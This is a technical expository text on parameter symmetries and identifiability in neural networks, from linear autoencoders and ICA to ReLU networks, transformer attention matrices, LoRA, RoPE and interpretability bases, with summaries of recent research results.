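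Suppose the autoencoder has reached the solution rotated by 45 degrees, with hidden units (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Their covariance is 2.5. Adding a little of the second unit to the first increases the first unit's share of x₁ and reduces its share of x₂. Subtracting a little of the first from the second reduces the second unit's share of x₁ and increases its share of x₂. The tangent of the angle shrinks as e^(−2.5t), so at a learning rate of 0.01, the angle falls from 45 degrees to 1 in about 160 steps. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 and the same learning rate, plain gradient descent needs about 29,000 steps to halve a small misalignment.

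With more units, the rule rotates every pair according to its covariance, always increasing the variance of the earlier unit. Unlike the correction in Sanger's rule, a closely related rule that orders the units the same way, this rotation cannot change the error. Bao and colleagues prove that, once the network has found the right space, the rotation separates the components whatever the starting angle, and that the ordered arrangement is stable. Near that arrangement, convergence speed depends on the smallest gap between the components' variances. They note that the update isn't the gradient of any loss function.

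One experiment, with 20 hidden units and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, compared six methods: equal weight decay, unequal weight decay, two versions of nested dropout, a linear variational autoencoder and the rotation-augmented gradient. Misalignment was measured as 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between each principal component and the decoder column closest to it. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method.

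Equal weight decay never separated the components. With gradient descent and momentum, the methods that change the loss converged slowly, and unequal weight decay was especially slow. The rotation-augmented gradient converged faster. Adam sped up the other methods, but it can't be applied directly to the rotation-augmented gradient.

A second test used 5,000 synthetic data points with 1,000 inputs each and varied the number of hidden units from 2 to 500. With momentum, unequal weight decay and the averaged form of nested dropout became much slower as the number of units grew, while the rotation-augmented gradient slowed far less. With Adam, the first two methods still failed to reach an alignment distance of 0.3 within 50,000 passes through the data when the hidden layer was large. That target is lenient, since a distance of 0.3 would result if every component were still about 33 degrees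 away from its closest column.

### Taking an SVD afterwards

Kunin and colleagues get the same components much more simply, by training with ordinary weight decay and taking the SVD of the decoder. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that extracting the components ought to be easy once training has found the right space.

The decoder for the digit images has 784 rows and 20 columns, so its SVD takes on the order of a million multiplications, compared with about two billion to compute the network's outputs for all the images once. To make the hidden units themselves represent the components, we can apply the rotation from the SVD to both layers.

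Neither Sanger's rule nor an autoencoder trained by gradient descent needs the covariance matrix, which has 16 million entries for 4,000 inputs. Sanger argued for his rule on this basis, but it gives the rule no advantage over the autoencoder. The rule does have an advantage when the components must be available while data are still arriving, or when the hardware can use only nearby signals to update each weight. For an ordinary linear autoencoder, there seems to be little reason to use thousands of training steps to find a rotation that an SVD finds almost immediately.

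In these experiments, Bao and colleagues found that the ill-conditioning barely showed in the training and validation loss. A network's error can therefore suggest that it is fully trained while its hidden units are still far from the components that the loss favours.

Special training rules would be more useful in nonlinear autoencoders, where an SVD of the weights can't separate the hidden units after training. But Zhan and colleagues argue that unequal weight decay and changed losses recover principal components only in the linear case, because a nonlinear mapping can alter how much variance each hidden unit has. They add a penalty that makes distances between hidden responses match distances in the data, and then penalise the variance of later units more heavily.

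### When variance does not determine the directions

None of these rules can recover components that the data don't define. The four points (±2, ±2), for example, have variance 4 in every direction, so nested dropout has the same error whichever direction it learns first. Unequal weight decay still makes the decoder's columns perpendicular and gives them different lengths, but any perpendicular pair of directions is equally good. If the variances are nearly equal, the components exist, but the rotation-augmented gradient converges to them slowly.

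Even when the components are unique, they need not correspond to whatever produced the data. Suppose two independent causes, s₁ and s₂, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we measure

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂.

The covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), as in the introduction to principal components. The components are therefore the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances 9 and 1. The coordinate along the first is a multiple of s₁ + s₂, and the coordinate along the second is a multiple of s₁ − s₂. Every rule in this section would give each hidden unit an equal mixture of the two causes on every run. Ordering by variance is a convention that makes the answer unique, but it doesn't ensure that the answer explains the data.

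Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the rotation differently. Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If we scale the two components above to variance 1, we get

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The variables z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, and so are any rotated versions of them, so we can't use covariance to choose a rotation. But z₁ and z₂ are not independent, because whenever z₁ is √2, z₂ must be zero. Rotating them by 45 degrees recovers s₁ and s₂, which are independent.

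We can find this rotation from the average fourth power. For the combination s₁cosθ + s₂sinθ, the average square is always 1, but the average fourth power is 1 + sin²2θ. This is 2 for z₁ and z₂, and it reaches its minimum, 1, only when the combination is one of the original causes, up to sign. A normal distribution with variance 1 has an average fourth power of 3, so minimizing the fourth power here finds the combinations least like a normal distribution.

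The method would fail if both causes were normally distributed, because independent normal variables with equal variance look the same after any rotation. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) explain in *σ-PCA* that ICA can identify the causes if at most one is normally distributed, but cannot determine their signs, sizes or order.

Kanavati and colleagues use four shapes to illustrate the difference between finding axes by variance and finding them by independence. Variance is enough for a rectangle or an ellipse. A square has equal variance in every direction, but independence still identifies the axes parallel to its sides. A circle has no preferred direction, so neither criterion works. The four points (±2, ±2) are the corners of a square, so independent component analysis, which uses independence, can find the two axes, while principal component analysis, which uses variance, can't.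 Kanavati and colleagues propose a method that orders components by variance and uses independence to separate those with equal variances.

ICA recovers the causes only if they are independent and combine linearly. A unique rotation alone isn't evidence that they meet these conditions.

### Ordered sparse autoencoders

Researchers have recently used ordering to make the analysis of language models more repeatable. A sparse autoencoder has a hidden layer that can be wider than its input, but only a few of its units are active at a time. Researchers train these networks on a language model's internal activations, hoping that each unit will correspond to a recognisable feature of the text. The features often differ between runs that start from different random weights.

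*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) applies nested dropout to sparse autoencoders. Its ordered sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the input from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on. The earlier Matryoshka sparse autoencoder adds features in a few groups rather than one at a time, so features within a group can still swap positions.

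The first test of the method used artificial data with known features. Each input had 80 dimensions and combined 5 of 100 features, some of which occurred much more often than others. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first two columns give the average cosine similarity between matched features, and the third gives the rank correlation between the learned order of the features and their true order by frequency.

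| Sparse autoencoder | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true features | Match with the true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.0339 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.0073 |

The second column matters most because two runs could agree with each other and both be wrong. The ordered version also came much closer to the true features. Wang and colleagues were surprised that it had the lowest error, since ordering restricts the possible solutions. In a second artificial test, the ordered version's features were about as consistent as those of the best alternatives and better ordered, but its error was higher.

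The results on language models were mixed. Sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features were trained on responses from Gemma-2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Feature order had a correlation of almost 0.8 between runs of the ordered version. Its early features were also more similar between runs than those of a Matryoshka version with randomly chosen groups, but this advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features. Averaged over all features, the ordered version was less consistent than both Matryoshka versions.

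High agreement can also come from features that training has barely changed. Two runs on a smaller model, Pythia-70M, used different text but the same starting weights. Their features matched almost perfectly in order, with an average similarity of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late features had hardly moved from where they started, and comparisons with the initial weights support this. The last units received too little training, as in Rippel and colleagues' networks. The runs on Gemma-2 2B started from different weights, so this can't explain their agreement on the early features.

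## Nonlinear networks and transformers: where the ambiguity survives

When a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, the next layer can't undo almost any mixing of the units. Suppose two hidden units compute x₁ and x₂, a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the output layer copies the results. The input (3, −2) then gives the output (3, 0). If we mix the hidden layer with the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the hidden values become 1 and −2, and the ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. The output layer then applies the inverse of M, which subtracts the second value from the first, and gives (1, 0) instead of (3, 0). Recovering the 3 requires the −2, which the ReLU has replaced with zero.

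A mixing matrix M can pass through the ReLUs only if applying it before them has the same effect as applying it after them. This means [Mh]₊ = M[h]₊ for every h, where [h]₊ is the ReLU applied to h. Let a and b be two entries in the same row of M. Setting the unit that a multiplies to 1 and all the others to 0 gives [a]₊ = a, so a can't be negative. Then changing the unit that b multiplies to −1 gives [a − b]₊ = a, so b must be zero whenever a is positive. Each row of M therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive, so M can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number.

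Other nonlinear functions allow different changes, which Zhao and colleagues list in their survey.

| Function applied to the hidden layer | Mixing that leaves the network's function unchanged |
|---|---|
| None (linear network) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering units and rescaling them by positive numbers |
| tanh, an S-shaped function | Reordering units and flipping their signs |
| Rescaling the whole hidden vector by an amount that depends on its length | Any rotation |

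The function in the last row is also nonlinear, but it has no preferred axes, so rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. In the other two nonlinear cases, the function acts on each unit separately, so general mixing of the units is not a symmetry.

### Reading the weights from the kinks

The unit [x₁ + 2x₂ − 1]₊ switches on along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. If the next layer uses this unit, the slope of the network's function changes abruptly along that line. Someone who knows only the function can find this kink and work out the unit's weights and bias, up to a common factor. A linear network's function has no kinks, so its hidden units can't be recovered this way.

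In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2023), Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres use the kinks to recover a deep network one layer at a time. If the network meets certain geometric conditions, its function determines all the weights and biases up to reordering and positive rescaling. Knowing the function on part of the input space can be enough. They also say identifiability matters for interpretability, since a hidden layer is more worth interpreting if the function determines its units. For deep tanh networks, Charles Fefferman showed in 1994 that, under mild conditions, the function determines the number of layers and units, as well as the weights up to reordering and sign flips.

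Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights, so all sufficiently similar weights are identifiable too. Near these weights, the only free directions are the rescalings, one for each hidden unit. A ReLU network with three layers of width 100 therefore has 200 free directions there, compared with 20,000 for the linear network of the same size.

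An open set can still be small. For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an exact test that covers all weights except special coincidences. It depends only on the signs of the weights and biases of the second hidden layer, whose inputs are never negative because they come from ReLUs. The weights are not identifiable if any of the following is true:

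- A unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
- A unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off.
- Every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all its other weights and its bias are negative.

If both hidden layers have ten units and every combination of signs is equally likely, their bounds imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of weights are identifiable. With two units per layer, the range is 37.5% to 76.6%. Training doesn't choose signs at random, so trained networks may have quite different rates.

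ReLU units that never switch off can be mixed like the units of a linear network. For example, if h₁ and h₂ are never negative, the ReLU has no effect on two units with inputs h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and 2h₁ + h₂ + 1. We can replace the first unit with the sum of the two and adjust the next layer to compensate. Any invertible mixing works as long as the new units also stay on. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that gradient flow also conserves the imbalance matrix of these units, with an extra term for their biases.

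The third case has no counterpart in linear networks. The functions [[x]₊ − 1]₊ and [[x − 0.5]₊ − 0.5]₊ both equal [x − 1]₊. The inner unit has its kink at 0 in the first and at 0.5 in the second, but the outer unit is off at both points, so neither kink appears in the output. This kind of ambiguity can involve several layers at once. In one of their constructions, each pair of adjacent layers is identifiable but the three layers together are not.

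### Duplicate and unused units

A network with more units than its function needs also has the two freedoms seen in the noise tests. It can contain duplicate units and unused units whose outgoing weights are zero. Duplicates can split their outgoing weight in any way that keeps the total the same, so a weight of 1 can become 5 and −4 as well as ½ and ½.

For networks that apply a polynomial to each unit, reordering the units may be the only freedom in the weights. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) study networks without biases and with a typical polynomial of high degree. They prove that with one hidden layer, the weights are identifiable up to reordering exactly when no unit is inactive or a duplicate. Rescaling is impossible because a typical polynomial doesn't turn a rescaled input into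 a rescaled output. They also prove the result for deep networks in which the degree of the polynomial grows from layer to layer. For deep networks that use the same typical polynomial throughout, the result still depends on a conjecture. The proof needs degrees far higher than those used in practice, such as 700 for ten hidden units.

Removing every unnecessary unit from a ReLU network doesn't guarantee that its weights are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weights for which no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. These weights can still be varied continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function.

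### Elephants in a ReLU network

Braun and colleagues repeated their elephant experiment with a ReLU network like those in the noise tests, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. After training, the similarity matrix of the hidden responses reflected the task. The responses of the 1,024 hidden units to 1,024 training images form a square table. Braun and colleagues then optimised the weights until this table resembled a picture of two elephants, with the one constraint that the network's predicted digit stay the same for every training image.

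This constraint is much weaker than keeping the function. The predicted digit depends only on which of the ten outputs is largest, so the outputs could change without changing the prediction. The predictions for new images could also change. The experiment shows that the hidden responses can vary widely while the training images keep their classifications, but the complete function might still determine those responses.

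Braun and colleagues therefore also made the same kinds of changes as in their noise tests, but in a way that preserved the function exactly. These changes alone produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. This result doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, which compare networks of the same size and exclude duplicate and unused units.

Rescaling alone can change the similarity matrix. Suppose the hidden responses to two inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If we triple the first unit and divide its outgoing weights by three, the responses become (9, 1) and (3, 3), and the similarity rises to 0.78. So in an identifiable ReLU network, the function determines which inputs activate each unit but not how similar the hidden responses are overall. In a linear network with weight decay, the function determines the overall similarity but not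 which inputs activate each unit. Weight decay would also fix the scale of each ReLU unit, by the same argument as on the hyperbola.

### Queries, keys, values and outputs

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain nonlinear units, but they also contain pairs of matrices with no unit-by-unit function between them. A transformer represents each token of text by a vector that successive layers read and add to, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. For a token with vector x, a head computes a query W_Qx, and for a token with vector y, it computes a key W_Ky. The inner product of the two is a score,

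xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky.

The softmax function then turns all the scores for one query into positive attention weights that add up to 1.

The score contains the query and key matrices only as the product W_QᵀW_K. If we replace W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q, the product becomes W_QᵀM⁻¹MW_K, and M cancels. With the matrix M from the start of this section, the key (3, 1) becomes (4, 1) and the query (1, 2) becomes (1, 1). The score is 5 in both cases. As *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains, the ReLU's restriction doesn't apply here because no function acts on the separate coordinates of the queries and keys. The softmax comes after M has cancelled in the inner product.

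A head also computes a value W_Vy for each token. It averages the values using the attention weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Each attention weight multiplies a whole value vector, so multiplying every value by an invertible matrix M also multiplies their average by M. We can therefore replace W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_OM⁻¹ without changing the head's output. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) works out this freedom and the product it leaves unchanged, W_OW_V.

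So we can interpret W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V, but not a single coordinate of a query, key or value. For a head with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values, each pair of matrices can normally vary in 64², or 4,096, independent directions without changing their product. Many models save memory by letting several query heads share one key head. According to *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025), all the query heads in such a group must use the same mixing matrix.

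Each pair is a two-layer linear network inside the transformer, so the earlier results carry over. If we take W_K as the first layer and W_Qᵀ as the second, gradient flow conserves W_KW_Kᵀ − W_QW_Qᵀ. For heads without position encoding, *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) derives the identity between the two gradients behind this law. Bento and Seabra point out in *GaugeQuant* (2026) that weight decay again leaves rotations as the only ambiguity. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) finds that training with momentum gives these rotations a conserved quantity that gradient flow lacks, an angular momentum.

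Between attention layers, many transformers use a block in which one set of hidden values passes through a nonlinear function and then multiplies another set, unit by unit. Bento and Seabra show that the weights can't absorb a rotation there because neither the nonlinear function nor the multiplication commutes with it. We can still rescale each value in the second set and undo the rescaling in the next matrix.

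### Low-rank updates

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adapts a large model to a new task by leaving an original weight matrix W unchanged and training only an update BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. Since r is much smaller than the width of W, A and B together have far fewer entries to train than W. The input passes through A and then B with no nonlinearity in between, so MA and BM⁻¹ give the same update for any invertible r-by-r matrix M.

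We can therefore see what fine-tuning changed from the product BA, but not from a single row of A or column of B. The spaces spanned by the rows of A and by the columns of B are also unambiguous, as in any network whose hidden width equals its rank. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves this by showing that M cancels in the formula for the projection onto each space. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) accounts for the ambiguity in another setting, where one network receives the LoRA factors of another as input. The receiving network is designed to make the same prediction for all equivalent factors.

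People who want to reduce the rank of an update often ask which of its r components matter least, but the factors alone don't determine this. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) fits a noise level for each component during training, which breaks the symmetry much as independent noise does in a variational autoencoder. For two fine-tuned models, adding components in the resulting order captured the update's total strength much faster than adding them in a random order, and came close to the order given by the SVD of BA. The SVD order itself can be computed directly, without this training.

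### Importance scores that depend on the split

Some methods measure the importance of each part of a network by the size of its gradient. If the function depends on two weights a and b only through their product, the gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. Multiplying a by c and dividing b by c leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the gradient for a by c and multiplies the gradient for b by c. We can therefore make the combined gradient as large as we like without changing the function.

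*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that rescaling attention heads in this way can produce any ranking of their gradients, provided no gradient is zero. Kim then rescaled the queries and keys of trained language classifiers and checked that the predictions stayed the same. In 66 such comparisons, the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling and the three with the largest gradients after it typically had only one head in common.

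In the most extreme case, Kim used the rankings to remove 22 heads from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Before pruning, the original and rescaled versions made identical predictions, but their rankings disagreed on four of the 22 heads. One pruned model classified 94.84% of reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing.

Ordinary training doesn't produce imbalances this large. In eight public models, Kim could balance the paired matrices by rescaling them with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But some rankings changed even under the mildest rescaling tested, and compression programs often rescale or rotate paired matrices before pruning. Balancing the matrices first, or measuring how the output changes when a head is removed, gave the same decisions for both versions in every comparison.

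### Rotary position encoding

The query-key product W_QᵀW_K contains no information about where tokens are in the text. Many current models add it with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every pair, or plane, has its own speed. When we take the inner product of a query and a key, only the difference between their positions matters, and the score becomes

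xᵀW_QᵀR(Δ)W_Ky,

where Δ is the distance between the tokens and R(Δ) contains one rotation for each plane.

If we mix the keys by M and correct the queries as before, the middle of this expression becomes M⁻¹R(Δ)M. To leave every score unchanged, M must commute with R(Δ) at every distance Δ. Stretching one axis of a plane doesn't commute with a turn. If we double the first coordinate of (1, 0) and then make a quarter turn, we get (0, 2), but if we turn first and then stretch, we get (0, 1). Rotating a plane or scaling both its axes equally does commute with a turn. M also can't mix two planes that turn at different speeds, because the difference between their angles changes with distance.

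One angle and one scale remain for each plane. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 planes, so its query-key freedom falls from 4,096 directions to 64. Weight decay removes the 32 scales. *Your Query Is My Key* credits a complete description of these symmetries, with and without RoPE, to Wang and Wang. The value-output pair keeps all its freedom because RoPE acts only on queries and keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes the smaller ambiguity as a side effect of a technique introduced for another purpose.

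With RoPE, the static product W_QᵀW_K is still the same for all equivalent weights, but it describes how the head scores tokens only at distance zero. A complete description needs W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K at every distance Δ.

### A measure built from safe products

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses these products to measure how strongly a head's scores can depend on position. At each distance Δ, the positional part of the product is

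P(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K − W_QᵀW_K.

The measure ρ is the ratio of the sum of the squared entries of P(Δ) to the same sum for W_QᵀW_K, averaged over the distances Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, …, up to the model's context length. Rotating or rescaling a plane changes neither product, so ρ is the same for all equivalent weights.

If a head uses only one plane and its query matrix has perpendicular rows of equal length, the ratio is 2(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle by which RoPE turns the plane at a given distance. The ratio is 2 for a quarter turn and about 0.0003 for one degree. A head therefore has a low ρ if its score depends mostly on slowly turning planes.

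Bento compared ρ with a test for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the latest token is A, an induction head attends to the earlier B. The test measures this attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, while ρ needs only the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Ten strongest induction heads all lie in |
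|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | the lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

The negative correlations make sense, because an induction head has to find matching content wherever it appears. But a low ρ isn't enough to identify these heads, since many heads with low ρ don't do induction. Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity. A head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given text, whereas a head with ρ = 0 can't use position at any of the sampled distances.

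A measure that is invariant under mixing can still change when the head's behaviour doesn't. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all the scores for one query has no effect on attention. If all tokens have the same value in one coordinate of the residual stream, a head can add such a constant through a plane that RoPE hardly rotates. This would enlarge W_QᵀW_K and lower ρ but leave attention practically the same. Bento expects weight decay to keep such terms small, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The results cover only models with RoPE and without biases, and ρ doesn't include the value-output product, so it doesn't measure what a head writes once it has found a match.

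Bento also applied ρ to YaRN, a method that extends the length of text a model can handle by changing the rotation speeds in all heads. In Mistral-7B, changing only the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 12.92 on short texts, while changing all of them raised it to 19.37. The comparison doesn't include a random half of the heads, so part of the benefit may come from changing fewer of them.

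### Rotating the residual stream

We can also rotate the residual stream without changing the network's output. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, which we can adjust to compensate for the rotation. The layers' normalisation still works if it only divides the stream by its length, which rotation doesn't change, and any further scaling is part of the matrices.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such rotations between nine versions of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed the activations of another worse than a constant guess would. McCann then used one batch of text to fit a single rotation between the two versions. After this correction, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, almost as much as on the version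 it was trained on.

The fitted rotations looked uniformly random, as we would expect if the random start determines the rotation. This is weak evidence, because a rotation fitted between two unrelated sets of activations might look random too. The restored reconstruction is much better evidence that the versions represent similar information in different coordinates. McCann tested only this model and a tiny two-layer transformer, and versions of a larger model may differ by more than a rotation.

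### Where a basis comes from

Even a safe product can be split into parts in more than one way. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix is the sum of the projections onto any two perpendicular directions, such as the axes. It is also the sum of the projections onto three directions 120 degrees apart, each scaled by 2/3. A researcher who wants to describe a product matrix in terms of parts needs a reason to prefer one decomposition over the others.

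The SVD picks out directions using only the product. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the query-key product and traces which earlier parts of the model write along each singular direction. The paper handles RoPE by rotating the token vectors instead of the weights, so each head still has a single product. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal found. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions matched the texts that most strongly activated the signal better than they matched random texts, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

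Mixing the queries and keys can't affect these directions. But the SVD always returns perpendicular directions, and the features a head looks for don't have to be perpendicular. Principal components mixed two independent causes equally in the earlier example for the same reason. The success rates suggest that singular directions are often useful, while the signals without a good description may be mixtures of several features.

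Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than the SVD and doesn't require them to be perpendicular. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decompose a weight matrix's computation into a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write another. They note that the weights alone don't determine the pieces, so they also use the model's activations. They allow an average of 32 active pieces per token, out of tens of thousands, and require these to reproduce the matrix's output. The same pattern of active pieces must also reconstruct the activations in the residual stream. The choice of pieces therefore depends on both the data and a preference for sparse activity.

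Cao and colleagues tested the pieces by giving a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asking it to find the odd one out. On one matrix from Gemma-2 2B, the model succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the rate for guessing, when the pieces came from an earlier method called VPD. This is good evidence that the new pieces are easier to understand, but another equally sparse decomposition might be just as easy to understand and give a different account of the same matrix.

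Bento and Seabra choose a basis purely to make it easier to store numbers with only a few bits. Such storage works badly when a few values are much larger than the rest, so they train rotations that spread activity evenly over the coordinates. At full precision, the rotations left Qwen-2.5 0.5B's perplexity unchanged at 9.56. With 4-bit weights, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 after the same training without them. Sparse methods call for the opposite, activity concentrated in a few coordinates. A head's values can be rotated either way without changing its function, so the function can't determine which basis is correct.

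Weight-sparse transformers build the preference into training by forcing most weights to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single nonzero weights in such models. They removed a weight, collected the places in the text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of the weight's effect, and keeping it only elsewhere preserved at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and to hold up on new text.

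About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in a model of Python code with 99% of its weights at zero. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, where 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, which is also dense, only 0.4% passed. All these weights run between the residual stream and nonlinear units. The nonlinear function already limits how those units can mix, but the coordinates of the residual stream may still be arbitrary in a dense model. Sparse training favors particular coordinates, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights.

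Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim see an advantage in weight-sparse models over learned decompositions, which may reflect the pressure to find a simple description more than the model's own computation. In a weight-sparse model, that pressure acts on the network itself, so the simple structure is really there. However, the findings are then about the sparse network, and a dense network trained on the same text may work differently.

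Choosing the sparsest weights can also give a clear answer that doesn't match the data's principal components. As we saw earlier, the three-two-three autoencoder can learn the same product from two data sets with different principal components. For both, the sparsest weights make one hidden unit compute x₁ and the other x₂. These are the principal components of the data set that varies along the axes, but for the data set that varies along the diagonals, each is an equal mixture of the two principal components.
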